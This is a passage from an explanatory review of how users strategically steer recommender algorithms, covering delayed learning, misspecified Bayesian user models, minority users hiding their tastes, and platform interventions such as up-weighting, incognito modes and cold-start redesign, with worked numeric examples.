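A platform can try to take the lead by making its recommender react more slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a leader that learns from an agent patient enough to mislead it. Their leader waits $D$ rounds before using what it observes, so misleading it lowers the agent's payoff immediately but brings no benefit until $D$ rounds later.

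With a discount factor $\gamma$ and payoffs between 0 and 1, everything that happens after the delay is worth at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ today. If this is no more than $\varepsilon$, a rational person will not give up more than $\varepsilon$ now to influence it. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the following delay, rounded up, is enough:

$$D = T_\gamma \log\left(\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad T_\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

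$T_\gamma$ is the effective horizon. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the delay is 6 rounds at $\gamma = 0.5$, 47 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 691 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

The user in the earlier cat video example gives up 1 by skipping a cat video, but once the feed adapts, each video is worth 1 more to her. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this improvement is worth 9 to her today if the feed adapts by the next video, so she skips. If the feed takes 22 videos to adapt, the improvement is worth slightly less than 1 today, and she does better to click.

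Delay also hurts the platform, because the recommender learns more slowly from honest behaviour. A simple way to add delay is to run $D$ copies of the learning algorithm in rotation, but this can multiply the total shortfall by $D$. Haghtalab and colleagues find more efficient methods for several games. In strategic classification, their bound grows with the fourth root of the effective horizon, apart from logarithmic factors, so it roughly doubles if people look sixteen times as far ahead. But on a feed of short videos, a recommender with a delay of 47 items could ignore most of what a user does in a visit.

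Cen and colleagues expect delay to fail because they think users consider only the long run. In the cat example, such a user would compare a feed worth 1 per video with one worth 2, and would skip the cat video even if the feed took a thousand videos to change.

The music-player experiment offers some support for this view. Participants who expected recommendations changed their behaviour even though the recommendations would come only at the end of the study. However, the wait was only minutes, and a user who discounts the future only slightly would do the same. To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to vary the delay and test whether people steer less when the wait is longer.

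### The cost of committing

In the two-by-two game, the recommender observes the user's strategy before it serves anything, so a user who commits to refusing tempting videos never has to refuse one. The theorems about no-regret learners do allow for a period of learning, but they average over so many rounds that losses during this period hardly affect the average payoff.

A real user takes this loss at the start. Suppose the recommender serves five tempting videos before it learns that she will refuse them. She gets 0 from each instead of 6, so she loses 30. Each valued video after that is worth 4 more to her than a tempting one, so she comes out ahead only after eight of them. If she closes the app sooner, she would have done better to watch the tempting videos. Shirali's model includes this loss, and a user who does not look far enough ahead serves the recommender's objective even though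 she is the leader.

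## Selective clicking when the recommender's picture of users is too coarse

A platform can benefit when users steer its recommender, even if it only wants clicks. If the recommender sorts people into a few crude types, a user who fits none of them may get a better feed by hiding some of her tastes, and may then click more often. Cen and colleagues (2023) model both this benefit and the later harm to the platform.

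### The repeated game

Before the first round, the platform commits to a finite set of user models and an algorithm. Each user model is a hypothesis about how someone responds to items, such as "clicks on 80% of horror videos and no comedies". The platform's belief is the probability it assigns to each model, and the algorithm turns that belief into recommendations. The user knows all this when she decides how she will respond to any item she might see.

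After the user responds to item $Z_t$ with behaviour $B_t$, the platform updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$\mu_{t+1}(i) = \frac{\mu_t(i)\,\hat q_i(B_t \mid Z_t)}{\sum_j \mu_t(j)\,\hat q_j(B_t \mid Z_t)}$$

Here $\mu_t(i)$ is the probability the platform gives to model $i$, and $\hat q_i(B_t \mid Z_t)$ is how likely her response would be if that model were right. Probability shifts toward the models under which her response was more likely.

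In this model, a strategic user works out where the platform's belief would settle under each strategy. She then picks the strategy that maximizes her average payoff after the belief settles, minus a penalty for the effort of acting against her immediate wishes.

### When no model fits

The platform is misspecified if none of its models matches the way the user behaves. Bayes' rule then shares out probability among models that are all wrong, and the belief tends towards those that make her behaviour least surprising. The measure of surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

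$$\mathrm{KL}(q, \hat q_i) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[\sum_{B} q(B \mid Z)\,\log\frac{q(B \mid Z)}{\hat q_i(B \mid Z)}\right],$$

where $q$ is her actual strategy and the average runs over the items she sees. It is zero for a perfect fit and infinite if she sometimes does something that the model rules out.

The best-fitting model can depend on which items she sees, and those items depend on the belief. Cen and colleagues handle this circularity with a theorem by the economists Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii. The theorem's procedure removes every model that some other model beats at all possible beliefs, then repeats with the remaining models until no more can be removed. The belief ends up among the models that remain. It settles if there is only one, but it may keep moving between them if there are several, in which case the strategic user judges her strategy by the worst case.

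Real recommenders can be too coarse in a similar way. Many represent each user and each item by a single vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and recommend the items whose arrows point closest to the user's direction. Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, prove that some items may then never appear together in anyone's top recommendations, even if each can appear there separately. Suppose four videos point north, east, south and west. A user arrow pointing north-east brings up the northern and eastern videos, but no arrow makes the northern and southern ones the top two, so someone who likes both can get only one of them in the top two at a time.

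Guo and colleagues propose giving each user several vectors. Longer vectors also allow more combinations, but *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vector's length still limits which sets of documents a search system can return. Even leading models failed on the paper's test, which was built from very simple queries.

### A horror fan who likes three comedies

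Cen and colleagues illustrate their model with a platform that sorts its videos into two categories, but the categories don't match the user's taste. She might love horror, for instance, while the platform files horror comedies under comedy.

Suppose there are ten horror videos and ten comedies, and she likes eight of the horror videos and three of the comedies. Clicking on a video she likes is worth 1 to her, clicking on one she dislikes costs her 1, and skipping is worth 0. The platform earns 1 for any click. It has three user models:

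- A horror fan clicks on 80% of horror videos and no comedies.
- A comedy fan clicks on 80% of comedies and no horror videos.
- An omnivore clicks on 80% of everything.

The recommender picks a video at random 5% of the time. Otherwise it picks videos in proportion to the chance that the user will click them, so a user it classifies as a horror fan sees only horror apart from the random picks. The table shows how its estimate of the user's tastes changes over her first few responses.

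| Her response | Horror fan | Comedy fan | Omnivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Clicks on a horror video | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Skips a comedy | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Skips another comedy | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Clicks on a comedy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last click is on a comedy, which the recommender assumes a horror fan would never click. Bayes' rule therefore sets the probability that the user is a horror fan to zero, whatever they clicked before, and no later behaviour can raise it.

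If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform therefore takes her for an omnivore and shows her all twenty videos equally often. She likes 11 of them, so she gets 0.55 per recommendation. If she clicks only on horror, her feed settles on horror and she gets

$$0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{20} + 0.95 \times \tfrac{8}{10} = 0.78.$$

The platform also earns 0.78 instead of 0.55, because she clicks more often. Holding back takes little effort once the feed has settled, because only about one in 133 recommendations is a comedy she likes.

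Cen and colleagues show in Proposition 5.2 when a strategic user benefits from such selective clicking. They assume that the share of videos she likes differs between the platform's two categories, and that random recommendations are rare enough. Under these assumptions, clicking on everything she likes is her best choice if and only if all of it is in one category. Otherwise, she does strictly better by clicking selectively.

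| Horror videos liked | Comedies liked | Payoff from clicking on all she likes | Payoff from clicking only on horror she likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | none | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The user in the first row has no preference to hide. The user in the last row likes both categories equally, so the proposition does not cover her. A horror feed would be no better for her than a mixed one, and she would miss the comedies that turn up at random.

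These results rely on user models that rule out stray clicks. Suppose instead that horror fans had a 5% chance of clicking on a comedy. If our user clicked on three comedies in ten, the probability of her exact responses would be $0.05^3 \times 0.95^7$ for a horror fan and $0.8^3 \times 0.2^7$ for an omnivore. The first is about 13 times as large, so the platform would still classify her as a horror fan and she could click on whatever she liked. With four comedies in ten, the omnivore model would fit better and she would again need to hold back. Allowing for occasional stray clicks therefore removes the need to steer for users who almost fit a type, but not for those who fit less well.

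### Why the platform gains too

Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting the platform never earns less from a strategic user than from a myopic one. A myopic user clicks only on videos she likes, so she and the platform earn the same amount. A strategic user changes her behaviour only if she earns at least as much as before. Every click that earns her a point also earns the platform a point, and any clicks on videos she dislikes would earn the platform additional points.

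More generally, Cen and colleagues describe steering as a form of coordination. The user knows something about her taste that the platform's models cannot represent, and she uses her knowledge of the algorithm to steer it toward a feed that suits both her and the platform. This requires their interests to be sufficiently aligned. In the example, a myopic user skips everything she dislikes, so the example does not cover people who spend time on videos they do not value.

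### Data that mislead the platform

The platform's gain lasts only while it keeps the same algorithm. Suppose it considers cutting how often it shows videos flagged as toxic to a hundredth of the current rate, and the flagged videos happen to be the eight horror videos our user likes and the seven comedies she dislikes.

The platform estimates that she clicks on 80% of all horror videos, but she actually clicks on the same eight every time and never on the other two. Its data still look reliable because, under the current algorithm, it expects 0.78 clicks per recommendation and gets 0.78. It then uses the same estimate to forecast the effect of the new algorithm. Since her feed would still be nearly all horror, it expects a slight drop to about 0.77 and decides against the change.

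But if she kept clicking only on horror, she would see little except the two horror videos she dislikes, so she would change her strategy.

| Her strategy under the new algorithm | Clicks per recommendation |
|---|---|
| Click only on horror she likes | 0.04 |
| Click on everything she likes | 0.60 |
| Click only on comedies she likes | 0.96 |

Her best strategy would be to pass as a comedy fan, but she would need a new account because the platform has already ruled out that model of her based on her old clicks on horror. The platform would then earn 0.96, a large gain, although it had forecast a loss. Cen and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a platform can be wrong about whether its payoff will rise or fall even when it predicts its current payoff perfectly.

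Showing her more comedies would not have revealed the mistake, because she would have skipped those too and given the platform more misleading feedback. Extra exposure can help when users respond honestly. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, for example, suggests that the campaign to promote a social good changed people's feeds because it produced evidence that routine feedback had not provided.

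Better user models do not necessarily solve the problem either. Cen and colleagues prove that even if a platform's models can describe almost any behaviour, and it switches to an almost identical algorithm, its payoff forecast can be wrong by nearly the whole range of possible payoffs. The result assumes that the variance of the platform's payoff is about the same whatever the user does. Such errors can happen because a strategic user may be nearly indifferent between two very different strategies, so a tiny change in the algorithm can make her switch.

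This is a worst case. The user in the proof gains whenever the platform's payoff is far from a certain value in either direction, and few people have preferences like that. The result shows that good data under one algorithm cannot guarantee a good forecast for another, but not how large the errors usually are. For myopic users, whose behaviour fits the exogeneity assumption, the error instead shrinks towards zero as the models become finer, as long as the new algorithm treats similar users similarly.

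### How a richer set of models can backfire

Cen and colleagues prove that when a platform's models of users are too coarse, adding more models to fix this can lower the platform's payoff, because a new model can take away the user's means of steering.

A different user likes five of the ten horror videos and one of the ten comedies, and the three models now assume click rates of 95% instead of 80%. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform treats her as an omnivore and she gets 0.30 per recommendation. If she skips the comedy, the platform treats her as a horror fan. She likes half of the horror videos it recommends, and she and the platform each get 0.49 per recommendation.

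Now the platform adds a fourth model, the casual viewer, who clicks on half of everything. Suppose a user sees two horror videos and two comedies, and clicks only on one of the horror videos. The probability of this is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ for a horror fan, who always skips comedies, and $0.5^4 = 0.0625$ for a casual viewer. The casual viewer model fits better, and its advantage grows if she sees more horror and keeps clicking on it at the same rate. The platform therefore comes to treat her as a casual viewer and shows her everything equally often.

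Skipping the comedy no longer gets her a horror feed, and on a mixed feed it gives her a payoff of only 0.25. To pass as a horror fan, she would have to click on about eight of every ten horror videos, including three she dislikes, which would give her about 0.20. Her best option is to click on everything she likes, which gives her 0.30. The platform's payoff also falls, from 0.49 to 0.30.

The new model describes her horror clicks better, since she does click on half of those videos, but it is badly wrong about comedies. If the platform had instead added a model of someone who clicks on half of the horror videos and no comedies, that model would have fitted her selective clicks best, and she would have kept her horror feed. However, a platform cannot easily tell in advance which addition will help.

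Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, find the same pattern in other games and compare it to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic worse. They show that a more flexible class of models can leave a learner worse off when it moves second or when both sides move at once, but not when it moves first. The platform in Cen and colleagues' model moves first and still does worse with more flexibility, because it is committed to Bayes' rule and a fixed algorithm. Without that commitment, it could ignore the casual viewer.

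### Trustworthy algorithms

Cen and colleagues conclude that a platform should give users less reason to steer, rather than try to outwit them. They call an algorithm, together with its set of user models, "$\kappa$-trustworthy" for a user if it meets two conditions. Write $W(q)$ for her worst-case long-run payoff from strategy $q$, $q^*$ for her best strategic response and $q^{\text{BR}}$ for the myopic one. The conditions are

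$$W(q^*) \le W(q^{\text{BR}}) \quad\text{and}\quad W(q^{\text{BR}}) \ge \kappa.$$

The first means she gains nothing by steering. The second guarantees her a payoff of at least $\kappa$ if she just clicks on what she likes. Without the second, a platform could stop people from steering by recommending only videos that everyone hates. Skipping them all would be users' best option, but they would get nothing from the platform.

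Trustworthiness depends on the user as well as the algorithm. The original video platform is 0.78-trustworthy for someone who likes eight horror videos and no comedies. But it is not trustworthy at any $\kappa$ for someone who also likes three comedies, because she can raise her payoff from 0.55 to 0.78 by steering.

Cen and colleagues give two reasons besides misspecification why people steer recommenders. First, a user may have moods or needs that the platform cannot observe. Someone who wants junk videos on some evenings and more serious ones on others may keep two YouTube accounts if the recommender can model her as wanting only one or the other. Second, the recommender may model a user perfectly but respond in a way she dislikes, for example by flooding her feed with a topic after one click.

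They recommend two interventions. One is to offer several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. The user can then ignore feeds that work badly for her and pick one that suits her mood, so the platform does not have to guess it. As long as the original feed stays the same, the extra options cannot leave her worse off. But she still has a reason to steer within each feed. Our horror fan, for example, would still hide her comedies from the personalised feed even if a chronological one were available.

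The other is to add feedback channels. If she could tell the platform that she wants horror and a few particular comedies, it would learn that its three types do not fit her and what a better type might look like. This works only if giving feedback takes little effort and the platform uses it well. Cen and colleagues argue for both interventions informally. They do not prove that either would make a given platform trustworthy, and they do not test either on users.

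They also acknowledge that some platforms have little reason to earn this kind of trust. A platform may gain more from steering than it loses through unreliable data, or its users may be unlikely to leave. In the first example, if the platform still earned 0.78 after becoming trustworthy for our horror fan, its current payoff would not improve. It would benefit only when it wanted to predict the effect of a change.

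### How much users need to know

Cen and colleagues assume that the user knows the algorithm and the set of user models perfectly. They call this a strong assumption, and expect the effects they describe to get worse without it. Our horror fan has to know how the platform divides up its videos, which types it recognises and that a single comedy click will count against her. If she clicks on a horror comedy because she mistakes it for one of the platform's horror videos, she loses the horror feed.

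People often cannot predict what a feed algorithm will do, according to an experiment with 1,250 participants in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026). Each participant saw a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants did best when an algorithm ranked posts by something that readily came to mind, used a single coherent concept, and applied that concept as they would. When an algorithm failed any of these three conditions, their accuracy was close to chance. Participants could predict even algorithms built on large language models if those algorithms met all three conditions, so complexity alone was not the obstacle.

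Many real feeds don't meet these conditions. Popowski and colleagues give dwell time as an example of a hidden signal that people would not readily think of. They also point out that people may understand that a feed favours engagement without being able to match the weights it gives to different kinds of engagement. Steering is probably harder than the task in their experiment, because a user has to predict how her own click will change what she sees later.

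Published code is of limited help. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI noted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that X's January 2026 release lacked information about the training data. PPC Land reported that X's neural network has replaced hand-written features. The code therefore contains no list of user types that someone could study to learn which one to imitate.

Hiding a rule can also hurt the decision-maker. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies strategic classification when people have to guess the rule, as with credit scores. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding the rule, and gives a condition under which this price is positive. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people who cannot see the current rule respond to an average of past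 ones, which raises the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes. In both papers, the decision-maker wants to classify people correctly, so the results do not show that a platform would get more clicks by explaining its feed.

Users can also learn by trial and error, and Li and colleagues note that folk theories change with experience. But a user can keep a wrong theory if it stops her from testing it. Suppose the platform learns to recognise people who like horror and a few comedies. Our user could now click on everything she likes, but if she hasn't heard of the change, she will keep skipping comedies. The platform will then keep treating her as a horror fan, and her feed will seem to confirm that skipping works.

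Selective clicking benefits both the user and the platform only if the user is roughly right about how the algorithm works, but her clicks can mislead the platform even if she is wrong.

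## How strategic engagement affects people with minority tastes

Steering can leave users worse off even when the platform shares their goals. Haupt and colleagues show this with the signalling model that grew out of their TikTok survey. In the model, the platform's only goal is for users to enjoy what they watch. But users have to show which group they belong to before they get suitable recommendations, and the burden of doing so falls mainly on those with minority tastes.

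### A cold start, then recommendations

A recommender has no data on a new user, which is known as the cold-start problem. The model addresses this in three phases. First, the platform commits to a policy, a rule for choosing which kind of item to recommend to a user based on how many of each kind she consumes. Then, during the cold start, she sees a random mix and decides what to consume. Finally, the platform applies its policy and recommends one kind of item from then on. She can steer only during the cold start. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that real recommenders keep learning, but they separate the phases to make the incentives easier to see.

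For each kind of item $j$, let $p_j$ be its share of the cold start, $\theta_j$ the share of such items that the user likes and $a_j$ the share she consumes. Consuming an item she likes is worth 1, consuming one she dislikes costs 1, and skipping is worth 0. Her expected payoff from the cold start is

$$\sum_j p_j \left(2\min\{\theta_j, a_j\} - a_j\right).$$

This is highest at $a_j = \theta_j$, when she consumes exactly what she likes. Haupt and colleagues call any departure from this a consumption distortion. The number of items she consumes of each kind follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, so she consumes none of kind $j$ with probability $e^{-p_j a_j}$. The recommendation phase is worth $\delta/(1-\delta)$ times the share of items of the recommended kind that she likes, where $\delta$ is her discount factor.

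The outcome depends on whether the platform expects users to steer its recommendations. If it does, it can choose the policy that gives the highest welfare after users respond, which makes it the leader in a Stackelberg game. A naive platform assumes that consumption reflects taste, so if a group of users skips all comedies, it concludes that they dislike comedies. Users know its policy and respond strategically, and Haupt and colleagues call the result a "naive platform equilibrium".

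Welfare is at least as high with the first kind of platform, because that platform could always choose the naive policy. However, it has to know people's true tastes, and most of its data may come from people who are steering. Haupt and colleagues suggest relying on explicit feedback, such as follows and "see less" buttons, because users can give it without passing up something they enjoy. But people use those buttons strategically too, like the listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song she hated.

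### Why minority users hide what they share with the majority

The paper's main example has majority-preferred, mainstream and minority-preferred items. The majority likes shares $(1, 1-\varepsilon, 0)$ of them, respectively, and the minority likes $(0, 1-\varepsilon, 1-\varepsilon)$. For example, the three kinds could be football, comedy and chess videos, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Both groups then like 90% of comedies. The majority also likes all football videos but no chess, and the minority likes 90% of chess videos but no football. Each kind makes up a third of the cold start, and the future counts twice as much as the present, so $\delta = 2/3$.

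The platform recommends chess to anyone who watched some chess or watched nothing at all, and football to everyone else.

Chess is a sensible guess for a blank record only if the minority is large enough. In the equilibrium that Haupt and colleagues describe, minority users watch all the chess and nothing else, while majority users watch whatever they like. A minority user then has a blank record with probability $e^{-1/3}$, and a majority user with probability $e^{-1/3}e^{-(1-\varepsilon)/3}$. The platform is exactly undecided when the minority's share of users, $\mu$, satisfies

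$$\mu\, e^{-1/3} = (1-\mu)\, e^{-1/3} e^{-(1-\varepsilon)/3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-\varepsilon)/3}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the minority is about 43% of users. The paper's formula for $\mu$ has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make the "minority" 57% of users.

Suppose a minority user watches everything she likes. If she watches a comedy but no chess, the platform classifies her as a majority user and recommends football. The probability of this is $(1-e^{-0.3})\,e^{-0.3} \approx 0.19$, and her loss from it is $0.19 \times 0.9 \times 2 \approx 0.35$ on average. She can prevent it by skipping all comedies, which loses her only 0.30 in the cold start. She therefore skips comedies, though she enjoys them, because the majority enjoys them too.

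Haupt and colleagues argue that the user also watches chess videos she dislikes. With these numbers, that isn't worthwhile, because a user who skips both football and comedies is already certain to be recommended chess. It would be worthwhile under a stricter policy that recommended chess only to people who had watched chess and no comedies, if the future counted five times as much as the present.

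| Minority user's plan (she skips football throughout) | Payoff in the example | Payoff with the stricter policy and a weight of 5 on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Watch everything she likes | 2.05 | 1.46 |
| Skip comedies | **2.10** | 1.47 |
| Watch all chess, liked or not | 2.03 | 1.51 |
| Skip comedies and watch all chess | 2.07 | **1.54** |

Majority users have almost no reason to distort their consumption. In the example, their best strategy is to also watch the comedies they dislike, which raises their payoff by less than 0.002.

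Some members of real minorities describe a similar caution. University of Colorado Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into 'dual experience' of LGBTQ users on TikTok* reports on interviews with 16 LGBTQ users in 2020. They felt that one unusual click, or watching the wrong video for too long, could change their feed significantly. Ellen Simpson, who led the research, said users had to be "constantly vigilant". One participant, a Black student, had reached gay TikTok but found it mostly white, and could find no feed for someone who was both Black and gay. The interviews can't confirm that TikTok responded to clicks the way these users believed it did.

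### When distortion is unavoidable

Haupt and colleagues prove that some users must distort their consumption if they are patient enough and three conditions hold. The conditions are that the naive platform's best policy recommends at least two kinds of items, that no user is indifferent between those kinds, and that every group likes some but not all items of each kind.

The proof compares a one-off cost with a lasting benefit. For some group, there is a kind of item that counts against them, so that consuming none of it raises their chance of getting their favourite kind. If this improves each later step by $C$ on average, it is worth $C\delta/(1-\delta)$ in total, while the cost in the cold start is at most $\theta_j$. Skipping pays if

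$$\delta > \frac{\theta_j}{C + \theta_j}.$$

As $\delta$ approaches 1, the benefit grows without limit and the cost stays the same.

The theorem does not cover the football and chess example, where some groups like all or none of the items of a kind and the minority likes comedies as much as chess. But the same comparison applies to the policy in the example. Minority users benefit from skipping comedies if their $\delta$ is above about 0.63, and theirs is 0.67, which is only just high enough.

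### The harm to other members of the group

When minority users distort their consumption, they affect how the platform treats the rest of their group. Haupt and colleagues state a theorem that, with two groups, each minority user would be at least as well off if the others in the minority consumed honestly and the platform adjusted its policy. They reason that if most minority users exaggerate, the platform comes to expect it, so each one has to behave just as stereotypically to be recognised.

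In the example, the harm arises because the platform loses a safe option. If minority users watched the comedies they like, the platform would learn that both groups enjoy comedies and could recommend them to anyone whose group it could not identify. A minority user would then like 90% of her recommendations whether or not the platform recognised her, so she would have no reason to skip comedies. Honest consumption by everyone is therefore also an equilibrium. But once minority users skip comedies, a naive platform concludes that they dislike comedies, and it has to guess between football and chess when it cannot identify a user's group.

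| Payoff over both phases | Minority user | Majority user |
|---|---|---|
| Minority skips comedies | 2.10 | 1.57 |
| Everyone consumes honestly | 2.40 | 2.49 |
| Platform recommends comedies to everyone | 2.40 | 2.43 |
| Platform knows everyone's group | 2.40 | 2.63 |

The theorem's reasoning works better for exaggeration than for skipping, because skipping can help the platform recognise the group. Suppose everyone liked only half of the comedies, and the minority liked all chess and made up 45% of users. In one equilibrium, minority users skip comedies and always get chess. If all but one of them stopped skipping comedies, the platform would recommend comedies to people with blank records. The one who still skipped them would then get chess only 28% of the time and be worse off, contrary to the theorem.

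Haupt and colleagues also use the example to show that recommending mainstream items to everyone can work almost as well as perfect personalisation. Users have no reason to steer because their consumption doesn't change what they are recommended, and each likes a share $1-\varepsilon$ of what they get. The paper compares this with a payoff of 1 for anyone the platform classifies correctly. But chess is also worth only $1-\varepsilon$ to minority users, so they lose nothing from mainstream recommendations, while majority users lose $\varepsilon$ per step.

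In the table, both groups do better when the platform recommends comedies to everyone than in the equilibrium with steering. For the majority, this is largely because the cold start is short. Majority users who watch everything they like still end up with a blank record 53% of the time, and the platform then recommends chess to them. With a longer cold start, personalisation would look better. A platform also has to know that everyone likes comedies before it can choose this policy, and it can't learn that from minority users who skip them.

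### Over-representing the minority

Haupt and colleagues propose three interventions. In the first, the platform acts as if the minority were larger than it appears in the data. If a group makes up a share $\nu$ of users, the platform treats its share as $\alpha\nu$, with $\alpha$ above 1, and scales down the other groups' shares. It could do this by adding copies of minority users' data to the training set. The platform then classifies ambiguous records as minority records more often, so minority users have less need to signal their tastes.

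This makes the majority worse off. In the example, the platform is undecided about what to recommend to users with blank records, so even a slight increase in the minority's weight leads it to recommend chess to all of them, including 53% of majority users. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that total welfare may fall.

The intervention also can't correct the platform's belief that minority users never do something. If they have all been skipping comedies, a naive platform assigns zero probability to a minority user watching one. Multiplying zero by $\alpha$ still gives zero, so anyone who watches a comedy but no chess continues to get football.

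Up-weighting has worked on recorded data, where users can't respond strategically. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) studied location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. They counted users as niche if the items they chose were less popular on average than the median user's. Niche users who were more active than the median accounted for 39% to 45% of all interactions, and their data especially helped improve recommendations for both niche and mainstream users.

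Liu and colleagues therefore gave more weight to active users and unpopular items. They measured recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appear in her top 20 recommendations. With matrix factorisation, a simple method that represents users and items as vectors, recall rose by 20% on average, and by 23% for niche users. With the stronger LightGCN model, niche recall rose by about 4% on the business reviews and hardly changed on the other two datasets. One earlier method, which raised the scores of unpopular items after training, cut overall recall by 10% on average.

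These results show that helping niche users does not have to make recommendations worse for others. But half of the users counted as niche, so the results do not show how well the method works for a small minority.

### An automatic incognito mode

The platform could instead promise not to learn from mainstream items. An incognito mode would switch on automatically whenever a user watched one, such as a comedy, so she could enjoy it without affecting her recommendations.

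*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a more general argument for such promises. The more strongly a decision depends on data that people can manipulate, the less informative the data become. A decision-maker can therefore make more accurate decisions by committing to use the data less than it otherwise would.

In the football and chess example, incognito mode lets the minority user watch comedies again, which is worth 0.30 to her. But the platform can no longer use comedies to tell the groups apart. Someone who watched neither football nor chess is now more likely to belong to the majority. If the platform recommends football to such people, the minority user's total payoff falls from 2.10 to 1.08, and she would now do better to watch chess videos she dislikes. If it recommends comedies to them instead, her payoff rises to 2.40. Incognito mode therefore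 helps her only if the platform has something suitable to recommend to users whose group it cannot identify.

Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that users may gain in the cold start and lose later. They also argue that letting a platform make promises that restrict its options cannot lead to worse equilibria, because restricting a player's options never creates new equilibria. That is wrong in general. If a promise rules out the policies the platform prefers, a policy it would otherwise have rejected can become its best option, and this can create a new equilibrium.

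Since February 2023, Spotify listeners have been able to manually exclude a playlist from the data behind their recommendations. In Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), an engineer explains that sleep music made up more than 30% of his own listening and filled his recommendations with piano and ambient tracks. The exclusion also covers past plays, so listeners don't have to decide before they press play. By October 2023, more than 20 million people had used the feature. On average, they played about 4% more recommended music than before and nearly 10% more music overall. Because they chose to use the feature, these figures don't isolate its effect.

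The feature offers less certainty than the promise in the model. According to Spotify's support page *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile* (live in August 2026), excluded listening will have "less impact" on recommendations, and songs from an excluded playlist still count if the listener plays them elsewhere. Listeners also have to find the setting and apply it to each playlist or track. An automatic mode would spare them this, but the platform would have to know which items are mainstream, and users would have to believe that it ignores those items.

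### Redesigning the cold start

The third intervention changes what new users see. Haupt and colleagues call one kind of item higher in quality than another if every group likes it at least as much, and more informative if the groups differ more in how much they like it. They argue that higher-quality items make the cold start more enjoyable and that more informative ones improve later recommendations.

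The two aims often conflict. The paper describes the three kinds of items in its example as impossible to rank by quality, but by its own definition comedies dominate chess, because the majority likes comedies more and the minority likes both equally. But the platform can't infer an honest user's group from whether she watches comedies. If it replaced them with equal amounts of football and chess, the chance that an honest minority user watched at least one chess video would rise from 26% to 36%, but her payoff from the cold start would fall from 0.60 to 0.45.

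The result on informativeness assumes that people consume honestly. If they steer, they may respond to a more revealing mix of items by behaving more stereotypically. The platform must also know in advance which items separate the groups, and it may have little data on a small minority.

If a recommender system asks new users about their tastes, they don't have to sit through videos they dislike just to steer the algorithm, though they could still answer strategically. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2025) uses a decision tree that presents one item at a time and chooses the next based on whether the user likes it, dislikes it or doesn't know it. Asking about an item's attributes as well as the item itself made later recommendations more effective.

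Users can also tackle the problem without the platform's help. Sato (2025), in *Solving the Cold Start Problem on One's Own as an End User*, presents an algorithm that selects items for a user to engage with on a new service so that her history there resembles her tastes on an old one. This could help someone whose tastes the new service would otherwise take a long time to discover, although she has to give up some freedom in what she engages with at first.

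### Measurement error and concentration

Users with minority tastes can get poor recommendations even if nobody engages strategically. In the model of *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a recommender that explores too little gives honest minority users popular items they don't like. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) shows that noisy data can have a similar effect even when the recommender is designed to maximise users' welfare.

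Suppose 10% of users belong to a minority, and the recommender receives a noisy score for each user, centred on 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority. Because the minority is small, the recommender treats someone as a minority user only on strong evidence. The noise in the table is the standard deviation of the score.

| Noise | Minority users who get minority items | Majority users who get majority items | Minority items as a share of recommendations |
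|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93% | 99% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 98% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 4% | more than 99% | 0.8% |

Haupt proves that if the noise is symmetric, meaning it blurs both groups in the same way, minority items' share of recommendations never exceeds the minority's share of users. Minority users' welfare also falls faster than the majority's.

If the noise is asymmetric, minority items can make up between zero and twice the minority's share of users as a proportion of all recommendations. The upper limit requires every minority user to produce the same signal as an equally large group of majority users. A user with that signal would be equally likely to belong to either group, so the recommender could give minority items to both. With a 10% minority, all minority users would then get the right items, compared with 89% of majority users.

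Haupt (2025), in *The Economic Engineering of Personalized Experiences*, points out that people may go to some trouble to make their preferences easier to measure, as some TikTok users say they do. This may stop an algorithm from treating users with minority tastes as part of the majority. But these users have to skip things they enjoy or watch things they don't, while majority users get suitable recommendations with little effort.

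## When time spent does not show what a user values

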